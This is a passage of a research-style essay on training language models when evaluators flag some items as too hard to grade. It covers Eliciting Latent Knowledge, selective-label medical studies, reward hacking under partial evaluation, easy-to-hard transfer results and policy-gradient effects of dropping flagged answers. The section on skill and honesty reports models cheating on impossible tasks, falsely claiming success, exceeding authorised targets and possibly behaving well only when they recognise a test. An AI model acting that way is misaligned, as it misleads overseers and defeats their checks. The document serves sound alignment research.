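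Ordinary evaluators are far from either figure. In the 1,000-task example, 30 wrong grades remain after the developer drops the flagged items. If those errors follow a pattern a model can learn, a model that predicts the evaluator's grades would match all 30 and so score better than one that always predicts the true grade. Dropping the flagged items therefore reduces the reward for simulating the evaluator but does not remove it.

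A correct label on a scene that fools people would favour the direct translator, but the developer has dropped or mislabelled those scenes. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to deceive other people and then label the result, since the operator knows what really happened. This defeats a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates the best-informed person possible, who would still miss a trick that relied on physics nobody understands.

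### Whether the tendencies are benign

Both reporters fit the labels equally well, so the outcome depends on which one training finds more easily, and there is a decent case that it would be the honest one. The predictor already represents what is going on, so reading off the answer should be simpler than building and running a model of human perception and belief. Christiano and colleagues themselves call honest generalisation plausible at first sight.

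"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" argues that a penalty for complexity may not favour the direct translator, which reports what the predictor knows, over the simulator, which gives the answer a human would give. The direct translator needs a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones, and this dictionary grows as very capable systems develop concepts further from ours. The simulator needs a model of human reasoning, whose size stays the same, so at some point it becomes the simpler of the two. A penalty on computing time runs into a similar difficulty, though the paper presents it as more hopeful because the direct translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made.

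Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or more sensitive to changes in the predictor's state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a human simulator could still earn this reward. It could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that a viewer would find consistent with the video. Its answers would vary as required but still contain nothing about the theft.

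The report rejects a training strategy if its writers can describe any coherent situation in which the strategy fails, however unlikely. That is a sensible standard for people looking for a guarantee, but these counterexamples do not show that training on confident labels will probably produce a human simulator.

Experiments give the benign view some support. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) trained models to answer truthfully when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". It then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on Alice's easy questions only. On Bob's hard questions, where the model's own output was untruthful, the probes still recovered the truth to a significant extent, and restricting their training to easy questions made them only slightly worse. A simple method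 could therefore find something like the direct translator. But the probe was a separate tool, and the model itself kept giving Bob's wrong answers. The experiment shows that the model's activations contained the correct information, but it does not show that a model trained on easy questions will give that information in its answers.

### Patients whose outcomes nobody can know

Researchers have measured the same difficulty in medicine. Many people resuscitated after cardiac arrest remain in a coma. If doctors and relatives withdraw life support, the patient dies and nobody learns whether the patient would have woken up. Researchers call this a selective labels problem, and it also arises in bail decisions.

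*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 such patients from one hospital in the northeastern United States. The outcome was known for 1,068 of them, of whom 726 regained consciousness and left hospital alive. It was unknowable for the other 1,429, because doctors had withdrawn life support in 867 cases and organ failure or another arrest had cut the patient's course short in 562. The known cases correspond to kept items and the unknown ones to flagged items.

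Unusually, the researchers also had a guess for each unknown case. Three to five specialists had read a summary and estimated the chance that the patient would have recovered with continued treatment. They chose from seven ranges, from no chance to more than 50%, and most of their ratings were 1% or lower. Shen and colleagues turned each range into a number, usually its upper end, and averaged the numbers for each patient.

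They then trained models to predict recovery from early facts such as age, heart rhythm and response to pain. One neural network learned from the known cases only. Others had a second term in their loss, which penalised the squared gap between the model's prediction and the experts' average on the unknown cases:

$$L = L_{\text{known}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{experts}}$$

The most strongly aligned network had $\lambda = 4$ and also gave 32 times the normal weight to known patients who did not recover, which pushes predictions down.

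Three measures describe the results. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher probability of recovery to a randomly chosen patient who recovered than to one who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The mean absolute error on unknown cases is the average gap between the model's probability and the experts' average, so 0.41 means an average gap of 41 percentage points. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for recovery, 0 for no recovery). Lower is better for the last two.

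| Model | AUROC, known cases | Brier score, known cases | Distance from experts, unknown cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees), known cases only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 0.405 |
| Neural network, known cases only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| XGBoost, with experts' averages as labels | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Neural network, moderate alignment | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Neural network, strong alignment | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

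The two networks had AUROCs of 0.882 and 0.884, so a developer who looked only at AUROC would see no reason to prefer either. Yet on the unknown cases, one network differed from the experts by an average of 41 points and the other by about 5.

The strongly aligned network came close to the experts, but its probabilities for the known cases were much less accurate. AUROC doesn't show this kind of error because it depends only on the order of the predictions. A model could divide all its probabilities by ten and keep the same AUROC, but its Brier score would change. Since 68% of the known patients recovered, a model that ignored the clinical facts and answered "68%" for everyone would have a Brier score of about 0.218, where lower is better. The moderately aligned network does slightly worse than that, and the strongly aligned one scores 0.407, nearly twice as high. The strongly aligned network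 had lowered its predicted chance of recovery for almost everyone, including patients who went on to recover.

A prediction can be close to the experts' estimates and still be wrong. The experts were guessing about events that never took place, and Shen and colleagues say that these guesses are not ground truth. If the experts share the pessimism that led to the withdrawal of treatment, the predictions of a model that matches them will be just as pessimistic. Predicting a very low chance for everyone is also an easy way to improve the score. The strong network's error was low partly because it did this, even for patients whom all the experts had placed above 1%.

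The study gives more mixed evidence for the four-step argument than the two AUROC figures alone. The Brier scores show that the two networks did not fit the known cases equally well, and the networks had also learned from different information, since only one had the experts' estimates. The two models that learned only from known cases allow a cleaner comparison. They use quite different methods, yet their average distances from the experts were almost the same, at 0.405 and 0.410. Averages can hide disagreement about individual patients, but there is no sign here that the models' predictions scatter at random outside the graded data. Both models tended to give the unknown patients relatively high chances of recovery, probably because most of the patients they had learned from did recover.

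Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, used similar data from 2,676 patients, 1,650 of whom had unknown outcomes after withdrawal of life support. They built ten random forest models that differed in how they handled the unknown cases. One left them out, one labelled them all "would not have recovered", and several used expert estimates in different ways. On the known cases, the ten models performed almost identically, with AUROCs between 0.921 and 0.927.

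The models' predictions differed widely on the unknown cases. Doctors often treat a 1% chance of recovery as the threshold for continuing life support. The model that left out the unknown cases put 30.1% of those patients at or below that threshold. The model built on the assumption that every withdrawal had been correct put 52.0% there, and the one that used the most hopeful of three expert opinions put 0.6% there. For 323 patients, or 19.6%, at least one model gave a chance of 1% or less while another gave more than 10%. The models also ranked the patients differently, so rescaling the probabilities would not have made their predictions agree. Seventy-four patients were in the bottom third of one model's ranking and the top third of another's.

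Schoeffer and colleagues distinguish this from the usual form of underdetermination, in which one set of correct labels allows several solutions. Their models disagreed because the developers had supplied different labels for the unknown cases. Two of the ten models used only known labels, one with inverse-probability weights and one without. No patient got a prediction of 1% or less from one of these and more than 10% from the other. So the main thing the known cases left open was the developer's choice of how to treat the unknown ones. Dropping flagged items, failing them by default and accepting a best guess can lead to very different models, and good results on the graded items won't show which policy was right.

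### When incentives draw effort away

Training only on graded items could make behaviour on ungraded ones worse, rather than just leaving it untrained. Economists have reason to expect that rewarding what a manager can measure may reduce the effort that goes into everything else. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the classic treatment, and its main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills, but schools also want teachers to encourage curiosity and clear thinking, which tests miss. Critics of the proposal feared that teachers would give up encouraging these to concentrate on basic skills.

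Let $t_1$ be a teacher's effort on basic skills and $t_2$ the effort on higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. The teacher earns a fixed salary plus $\alpha$ for each unit of measured performance. $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits to the school of slightly more effort of each kind, $C(t_1,t_2)$ is the teacher's own cost of effort, $r$ is the teacher's aversion to risk and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the test. If the best contract leaves the teacher doing some of both, its bonus rate is

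$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

The subscripts on $C$ mark second derivatives, and the important one is $C_{12}$. If it is positive, work on one task makes work on the other harder, as when both compete for the same hours. The school should then pay a smaller bonus for test scores, and in some cases none. If $C_{12}$ is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, and the school should pay a larger bonus than it otherwise would.

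Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a fixed wage with no bonus can be best even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. Their example is a building contractor whose unmeasured care is essential to the job and who can shift attention freely between care and speed. The result assumes the contractor will do some work without a bonus, as people often will.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI. They assume that output quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the AI has limited effort, and that its behaviour responds to evaluation. Let $w_i$ be the true importance of dimension $i$, $r_i$ its weight in the reward, and $\lambda$ the degree to which reward drives behaviour. The AI then acts as if a measured dimension had weight $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i$ and an unmeasured one only $(1-\lambda)w_i$.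 Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured dimensions never get more effort than they should, and that under fairly mild conditions they get less.

Suppose there are two dimensions, only one of them measured, with all importance and reward weights equal to 1 and $\lambda = 0.5$. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the ideal split of effort is 50–50, but the model puts 80% into the measured dimension.

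This also applies well to an ungraded part of a graded answer. A coding model with a limit on its output has to divide it between making the tests pass and explaining the code. If evaluators grade only the tests, tokens used for explanation could have earned reward elsewhere, so training will tend to reduce the explanation. A length penalty strengthens this effect.

The teacher analogy applies much less well when the developer drops a whole *item*. A teacher divides one working day among all duties, but a model usually gets a fresh budget for each task, so effort on an easy proof takes nothing away from a hard one. Teachers also know which duties count toward their pay, while a model may be unable to detect that evaluators would flag a particular task. And since dropped items contribute no update, training never directly rewards low effort on them.

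Graded training can still change behaviour on dropped tasks, because the same weights produce both. A habit of writing whatever satisfies the evaluator could spread from easy proofs to hard ones, and so could a habit of checking each step. The spread of careful checking resembles the case where $C_{12}$ is negative, in which rewarding the measurable task also helps the other. The theory does not determine the sign, and finding it requires experiments that train models on easy tasks and test them on hard ones.

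## Does training on easy tasks carry over to hard ones?

Dropping hard tasks does little harm if a model trained only on easy ones improves at the hard ones anyway. Researchers test this easy-to-hard transfer on questions whose answers they already have. They train a model only on the easy questions, then use the known answers to grade its attempts at the hard ones.

### Early optimism

The best-known positive result comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (early 2024), in which Hase, Bansal and colleagues asked whether developers need hard training data at all. Such data is expensive and often wrong. They note that even people with PhDs can make errors on as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems.

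The experiments used four sets of questions, covering school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, general-knowledge trivia, and mathematical word problems. The researchers split each set into easy and hard questions by human measures such as school grade, expert rating or the number of reasoning steps. They then gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model either easy or hard examples and tested it only on hard questions. In some runs, the only training was eight or ten worked examples in the prompt. In others, they used 160 examples to train a small add-on to the model.

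Their measure is the supervision gap recovered:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

All three terms are a model's accuracy on hard questions, after it has seen easy examples, hard examples or no examples. A value of 100% means easy examples helped as much as hard ones. Hase and colleagues usually found values between 70% and 100%.

The formula also gives the price of exclusion. What a developer loses on hard tasks by training only on easy ones is

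$$\text{Hard} - \text{Easy} = (1 - \text{SGR})(\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised})$$

If correctly labelled hard examples would raise accuracy from 50% to 60%, an SGR of 70% means that the developer gives up three points.

Transfer weakened as the difference in difficulty grew. With examples in the prompt, eighth-grade science questions recovered 74% of the gap on college questions, and even third-grade questions recovered 57%. Hase and colleagues think the examples draw out knowledge the model already has from pretraining, which is plausible because ten third-grade questions can't teach college physics. If so, the result covers only hard tasks that the model could in some sense already do. They also could not rule out that the model had seen the test questions in pretraining.

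Hase and colleagues also tested the effect of labelling errors, assuming that hard examples are mislabelled twice as often as easy ones. Once 10% of the easy examples and 20% of the hard ones were mislabelled, training on the easy examples gave better accuracy on hard questions. The gap in error rates is much wider in the 1,000-task example, where the evaluator errs on 2% of the unflagged easy tasks and 45% of the flagged hard ones. But Hase and colleagues compared training on easy examples with training on hard ones, while a developer who keeps the flagged items trains on both.

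### Graders that transfer better than solvers

A few months later, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) took a different approach in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They suspected that the ability to grade solutions transfers better than the ability to write them. They used MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels, and treated levels 1–3 as easy and levels 4–5 as hard. The hard problems came without answers or solutions, which roughly matches the situation of a developer whose evaluators have flagged items they cannot judge.

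Researchers trained reward models on the easy levels and used them to score attempts at all levels. The reward models transferred to the hard problems. When the final answer was chosen by a vote among many solutions from a model, weighting the votes by these scores beat a plain vote, and the advantage was larger on the hard problems.

The benefit shrank when Sun and colleagues used the scores as a reward in training. These are their results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained from two different sets of worked solutions. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

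| Training | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| First set, imitation of easy solutions only | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| First set, then PPO with the easy-trained grader | 45.4% | 14.9% |
| Second set, imitation of easy solutions only | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Second set, then PPO with the easy-trained grader | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Second set, imitation of solutions at all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% |

The test has about 262 hard problems, so the rise from 12.2% to 14.9% is about seven more problems solved, and the rise from 14.9% to 16.0% is three more. Sun and colleagues claim that their best model scored 34.0% overall, beating the 33.0% scored by an earlier model trained on every difficulty level. Nearly all of the best model's improvement over its starting point came from easy problems.

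The last row shows an odd result that helps the case for exclusion. Adding the hard solutions raised accuracy on easy problems, perhaps only because the training set was larger, but did not raise it on hard problems.

Using a grader trained on easy tasks to train a model on hard ones can lower accuracy. When Sun and colleagues added the hard problems to training with an iterated form of DPO, accuracy on hard problems was 10.7%, compared with 16.0% when they used the same method on easy problems alone.

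### Ten levels of difficulty

Both of these papers divided tasks into just easy and hard, so many of their "hard" questions may have been only a little harder than the training data. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used ten levels and rated difficulty using models rather than people.

They borrowed item response theory from educational testing, which estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. Their test-takers were language models whose answers were already public on a leaderboard, between 4,354 and 5,870 of them for each dataset. If model $j$ has ability $\theta_j$ and question $i$ has difficulty $\beta_i$, the chance of a correct answer is

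$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance, and one that is a unit abler has a 73% chance.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each of six datasets into ten difficulty levels of equal size. They fine-tuned a model on one level, tested it on the other nine, and repeated this for every level. The datasets cover school science, grade-school and competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and two kinds of reasoning puzzle. They used seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

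Transfer was strongest between neighbouring levels and shrank as the gap widened. On the exam questions, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest level did well on nearby easy levels but got worse on the harder half. At large gaps, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the same model with no fine-tuning. Training on hard questions did not reliably help either, since on one set of puzzles it made models worse at easy ones. Transfer also varied considerably by dataset. There was almost none in any direction on school science, while on grade-school mathematics there was a moderate amount for the Qwen models and almost none for the Llama models.

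These findings count against easy-to-hard transfer as a general rule, but some of the drop below the untrained model may come from the training method. In the ten-level experiment, Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, which can damage a model whatever the difficulty of the data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the official MATH training set and saw its test accuracy fall from 68.8% to 23.6%. Accuracy still fell, to 42.0%, when the training answers included detailed reasoning. Reinforcement learning on the same problems raised accuracy from 68.8% to 74.0%.

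The levels were also small, with 117 questions each in the 1,170-question school science set. A developer who drops flagged items trains on several levels rather than one. If the evaluator can judge levels one to seven, the developer keeps all seven, and level eight is only one step harder. Going by Kordi and colleagues' results, transfer should then be decent just beyond the evaluator's limit and poor far beyond it.

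### Difficult for whom?

Kordi and colleagues also compared their difficulty scores with human measures, such as school grade, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the questions in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The highest correlations were 0.56, for answer length in competition mathematics, and 0.49, for reasoning steps in grade-school mathematics. Most were close to zero and some were negative, such as −0.08 for reasoning steps in competition mathematics.

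This may explain much of the early optimism. If school grade poorly predicts which questions are hard for a model, a set of third-grade questions will include many hard ones. A model trained on this "easy" data has then also trained on difficult questions, so the jump to "hard" data is smaller than it looks.

The effect of dropping flagged items depends on whether the evaluator and the model find the same items hard, because flags reflect what is hard for the evaluator. Suppose items are divided into ten equal levels by how hard they are for the model, and a developer drops the fifth that the evaluator finds hardest. If the two orders of difficulty are unrelated, each level loses about a fifth of its items and all ten stay in training. If the orders are identical, the top two levels disappear, and the model can learn to handle them only by transfer from easier items.

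Human evaluators are probably closer to the unrelated case, while a language model evaluator, perhaps with similar training data, is probably closer to the identical one. So dropping 200 items flagged by a model may well reduce transfer more than dropping 200 flagged by people, even though coverage is the same.

None of these experiments used items that evaluators had actually flagged as too hard to judge, so this is an inference from proxies. Grade level and answer length are crude measures of what people find hard, and Hase and colleagues found that such measures agree poorly with one another. Judging an answer also differs from producing one. Someone who could not have found a proof may still be able to check it, and would then have no reason to flag it.

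### Results from reinforcement learning

With reinforcement learning, the evidence points in several directions.

Chen and colleagues ran the experiment most similar to the ten-level one. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort MATH problems into five levels, from applying a single rule to building proofs from axioms, and then trained separate models on each level with GRPO. The table gives accuracy on level 5 problems only. The two right-hand columns use problems from the training sets, so the starred models had already trained on their test problems.

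| Trained on | 3B model, test problems | 7B model, test problems | 3B model, training problems | 7B model, training problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 22.5% | 50.0% | 43.5% | 52.0% |
| Level 1 | 32.5% | 50.0% | 41.0% | 52.0% |
| Level 2 | 35.0% | 47.5% | 42.5% | 54.0% |
| Level 3 | 45.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% | 56.5% |
| Level 4 | 47.5% | 55.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| Level 5 | 47.5% | 52.5% | 46.5%* | 64.0%* |

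Chen and colleagues conclude that models trained on easy levels fail to generalise upward, but some of their results show partial generalisation. Training the small model on level 1 raised its level 5 test accuracy by 10 points, which is 40% of the 25-point gain from training on level 5 itself. Training on level 3 produced 90% of that gain. The larger model learned nothing useful from level 1, but it hardly gained from level 5 either. All the test scores are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that each level has 40 problems and a 2.5-point difference is a single problem. Chen and colleagues also picked the version of each model that did best on this same test, which inflates the score of every trained model. The pattern is clearest in the right-hand column, where results gradually improve as the training level approaches the test level.

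Other experiments favour hard tasks more strongly. In *Chart-RL* (2026), which trained models to answer questions about charts, training on easy tasks lowered scores on two outside benchmarks by about 1%, while training on hard tasks raised them by 16.8% and 11.5%. These are relative changes, so the 16.8% gain is a rise from about 35 to 41 points. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) covers models that act in simulated environments. For a 3-billion-parameter model in AlfWorld, a text version of household chores, training on hard tasks led to scores 8.7 points higher than training on easy ones. In BabyAI, a grid world with simple instructions, easy tasks did better by 1.3 points. Training on easy tasks first and hard ones afterwards worked best in most cases, which suggests that easy tasks are more useful as preparation for hard ones than as a substitute.

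Training on hard data can also make a model worse at some tasks. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, fine-tuned models that process images as well as text. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on hard photographs improved by 7 points at classifying ordinary photographs but lost 14 points on artistic renditions of the same kinds of object. When trained on easy photographs instead, it improved by 2 points on the renditions.

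### Why the results disagree

Much of the conflict comes from different definitions of "hard". In *Chart-RL*, hard tasks were those the model initially got right about 20% of the time. Lu and colleagues called an item hard only if the model failed all eight attempts. A task with a 20% success rate has an 83% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. Most of *Chart-RL*'s hard tasks would therefore probably have counted as medium for Lu and colleagues, whose medium items did no such damage.

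The training method matters for the same reason. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from tasks it always fails, so the items that did the harm in Lu and colleagues' experiment would have no effect. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to imitate answers it could not have found. A model that already solves 90% of its tasks also has little left to learn from them. Reinforcement learning gains most from tasks of intermediate difficulty, and a comparison of "easy" and "hard" sets mainly shows which set contains more of those.

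Problem difficulty hardly matters in on-policy distillation, which uses a different kind of feedback. A student model attempts a problem, and a teacher model scores every token of the attempt. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) compared training on 25,000 problems that the teacher always solved, 25,000 that it never solved, and 25,000 chosen at random. The students finished with almost the same accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Training on grade-school problems alone gave more than 80% of the usual improvement. The student was learning the teacher's way of reasoning, which is visible on any problem.

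This result strongly supports exclusion if a suitable teacher exists. But the teacher must already have the ability the student lacks, and in these experiments the teacher worked best when it shared a base model with the student. Such a teacher may not exist for a task that no available evaluator can judge.

Under most methods, how well training carries over depends on how much the new tasks differ from the training tasks, whether in difficulty or in other ways. In *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026), gains on programming problems shrank as the problems became less similar to the training problems, and this pattern held when the training set grew from 64 problems to 256. Chen and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 closely related mathematics problems. Its score rose 7.25 points on the problems closest in meaning to the training set and fell 2.5 points on the most distant.

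Training can also fail to carry over from one format to another. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) wrote the same planning problems as code, as graphs and in ordinary language. Models trained on the code or graph versions did not reliably improve on the worded ones, although the solution method was identical. Prose is often harder to check than code, so dropping items that evaluators say they cannot judge may remove a whole format along with the difficult cases. Training on graphs and then on worded problems reached 78.2% accuracy, compared with 69.8% for the same amount of training on worded problems alone.

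Developers therefore probably lose the most from excluding items in reinforcement learning, when the excluded tasks are ones the model sometimes solves and differ a lot from anything still in the training set. However, the reinforcement learning experiments all had a reliable way to check answers to the hard tasks. They measure what a developer loses by not having a good grade, which is the rejection cost that Chow's rule requires. They do not show that a grade from an evaluator who cannot judge the task would have helped as much.

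### Relying on transfer that nobody can check

Some researchers would deliberately use transfer to cover the tasks that evaluators cannot grade. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, described one such approach in the post *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. Scalable oversight means helping people to judge difficult work, for instance with AI assistants that criticise it. Leike suggests using it wherever it works and relying on generalisation elsewhere, such as on tasks where judging an answer is no easier than producing one. To get truthful answers to questions that people cannot answer, developers would train a model on questions that people can answer and count on the model to generalise the concept of truth to the rest.

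Leike has doubts about this use of the idea, calling it a "leap of faith on generalization." Developers might have plenty of data on transfer in other settings, and results from very expensive checks in a few cases, but they would still be guessing about the tasks that matter. A superhuman model would probably also know which tasks those were, and they would be a natural place for it to pursue any aims of its own. Leike therefore prefers to use generalisation as a cross-check, for example by comparing a model's claims with those of a copy trained differently.

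Bowkis and colleagues extend this objection by distinguishing the true task from a training proxy, an easier task that developers can grade. For example, if the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, a proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A model that masters the proxy may have learned what makes models honest, or only what makes them pass those tests. To find out which, developers would have to judge the experiments it designs, but they chose the proxy because nobody could do that reliably.

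They suggest that researchers could either develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict transfer without measuring it, or get better at evaluating the true task. Better evaluation would remove much of the need for transfer, since developers could grade the true task directly, although training on the proxy might still be cheaper.

Defenders of transfer can point out that models already do well at some tasks without clear criteria, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people judge writing fairly reliably, so developers can train on it directly, and success there is little evidence of transfer. That seems right about writing, but the transfer experiments offer defenders a better argument. These experiments imitate the problem by hiding answers that somebody knows. If transfer held up across many such gaps between easy and hard tasks, it would be reasonable to expect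 it to hold across the next one.

The dispute depends on whether the hidden-answer experiments resemble the real case. Hase and colleagues could test only on questions that people had labelled reliably, and they warn that the results may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems. Both they and Kordi and colleagues found a decline at larger gaps in difficulty, so extrapolating much further is risky. Bowkis and colleagues suggest more realistic tests, such as tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot, or research problems that people solved after a model's training data ends. These would measure transfer past the limits of some evaluators, which is better evidence than tests based on school grades, but they would not cover tasks that no one can judge.

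### Skill and honesty

All of these experiments measure whether a model gets hard questions right. Developers also want a model to say when it cannot do a task, and this honesty may not transfer along with skill. A model that succeeds at nearly every item kept in training rarely has a failure to admit, so its grades will be much the same whether or not it would admit one. This is another case in which the training data does not determine how a model will behave.

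Impossible tasks separate the two, because greater skill cannot produce a legitimate solution to a coding task that has none, and evaluators know that any claim of success is false. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from two developers' system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives other figures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, has newer figures from a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task.

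| Model | Conduct | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Falsely claims to have finished an impossible coding task | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cheats on impossible coding tasks | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Cheats on impossible coding tasks | 45% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Cheats on impossible coding tasks | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards | Goes beyond the authorised target | 48% |
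| GPT-6 Astra | Goes beyond the authorised target | 0% |

The rates for different kinds of conduct are not comparable, but most are high for models that were among the most capable of their time. Models that were good at solvable coding tasks were not reliably honest about unsolvable ones. Bowkis and colleagues add that such behaviour appears to get worse as tasks get harder. The figures do not show that dropping flagged items caused it, because nobody compared models trained with and without such items. Models could have learned the same habit on graded tasks through ordinary reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a flaw in the grading, and easier training sets may even reduce it.

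A prompt that discouraged cheating lowered Claude Mythos Preview's rate from 37.5% to 20.0%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's only from 45.0% to 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, Opus 4.6's rate rose with the prompt, from 24.0% to 31.6%.

Honesty has also improved quickly on some measures. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's reading of Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, against 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-6 Astra's score of zero is better still, but OpenAI based that test on a known incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, so it covers a kind of misconduct the company was already watching for.

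OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It advised reading the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* goes further, arguing that some of the model's apparently better-aligned behaviour may be a warning sign. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its record on impossible tasks is weak evidence of how it will behave on tasks that evaluators really cannot judge, where a false claim of success could look exactly like a true one.

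## How dropping flagged outputs can favour outputs that avoid the flag

Reinforcement learning moves probability between a model's answers to the same task, so an answer dropped from training can still gain or lose probability. For example, if an evaluator flags six of ten answers as impossible to judge, training on the other four can make those six more or less likely. Whether this happens depends first on the kind of flag.

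A task-level flag creates no incentive, because no answer can change it. If an annotator who can't read Korean flags all 16 answers to a Korean prompt, the algorithm has no rewards to compare and leaves all 16 as likely as they were. If the annotator instead flagged Korean answers to English prompts, the flag would be output-level, and training could make Korean answers more or less common.

### The push on a flagged answer

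The direction of the effect follows from a small model of the training step. Take a task with a fixed list of possible answers. The model gives each answer $y$ a score $z_y$, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}}}$$

A policy-gradient algorithm samples an answer $y$, subtracts the baseline $b$ from its reward $r(y)$, and adjusts all the logits. The adjustment to the logit of one particular answer, $F$, is proportional to

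$$\big(r(y)-b\big)\big(\mathbf{1}[y=F]-\pi(F)\big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y=F]$ is 1 if the sampled answer was $F$ and 0 otherwise. A well-rewarded answer raises its own logit and lowers all the others, including $F$'s.

Now let the evaluator flag $F$ every time, and let the developer drop it. Sampling $F$ no longer does anything, so only the kept answers affect its logit. Averaged over those answers, the push is

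$$\text{push on } F = -\,\pi(F)\cdot P(\text{kept})\cdot\left(\bar r_{\text{kept}} - b\right)$$

Here $P(\text{kept})$ is the chance that a sampled answer receives a grade, and $\bar r_{\text{kept}}$ is the average reward of graded answers. Under a task-level flag, $P(\text{kept})$ is zero, so the push is also zero.

A developer who kept $F$ and gave it a reward of $b$ would get the same result, because $r(F)-b$ would be zero and sampling $F$ would again produce no update. Dropping an answer is therefore equivalent to giving it a reward equal to the baseline. Ordinarily the baseline affects only how noisy training is, since the algorithm subtracts the same amount from every answer's reward. When the developer drops flagged answers, the baseline also determines the effective reward for those answers.

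Suppose a task has three possible answers, A, B and F. A has a probability of 0.2 and earns a reward of 1, while B has a probability of 0.5 and earns 0. F has a probability of 0.3, and the evaluator always flags it. Dropping F leaves A and B, which have a total probability of 0.7 and an average reward of 0.2/0.7, or about 0.286.

| How the developer sets the baseline | $b$ | Push on F |
|---|---|---|
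| No baseline | 0 | −0.06 |
| Average reward of the kept answers | 0.286 | 0 |
| Average over all answers, with F counted as 1 | 0.5 | +0.045 |
| Average reward on other, easier tasks | 0.6 | +0.066 |

In the first row, training makes the flagged answer less likely, which is flag avoidance. The last two rows show what can be called flag seeking, where training makes the flagged answer more likely even though nobody has judged it to be good.

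Small changes to the setup can reverse the push on F. If B earned −1 instead of 0 and there were no baseline, the average kept reward would be about −0.43 and the push on F would be +0.09 instead of −0.06. A dropped answer would still count as zero, but that would now be more than a wrong answer earns.

When all tasks share a single baseline, training favours unjudgeable answers on the tasks that the model usually fails. Suppose the baseline is the model's average reward over its whole training set, 0.6. Dropping a flagged answer then has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0.6. On an easy task where graded answers average 0.9, that is less than the typical reward, so the model learns to avoid the flag. On a hard task where graded answers average 0.2, it is three times the typical reward, so the model learns to produce answers that get flagged.

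### When the baseline is the average kept reward

The neutral choice is to leave flagged answers out of both the baseline and the update. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, using a method that trains a separate, removable set of weights on flagged outputs. Their flagged outputs tended to earn high rewards, so including them would have raised the baseline and, on average, trained the model against the kept outputs. They point out that a small group of answers to a task may contain only one unflagged answer, whose reward then equals the baseline, so the model learns nothing from it.

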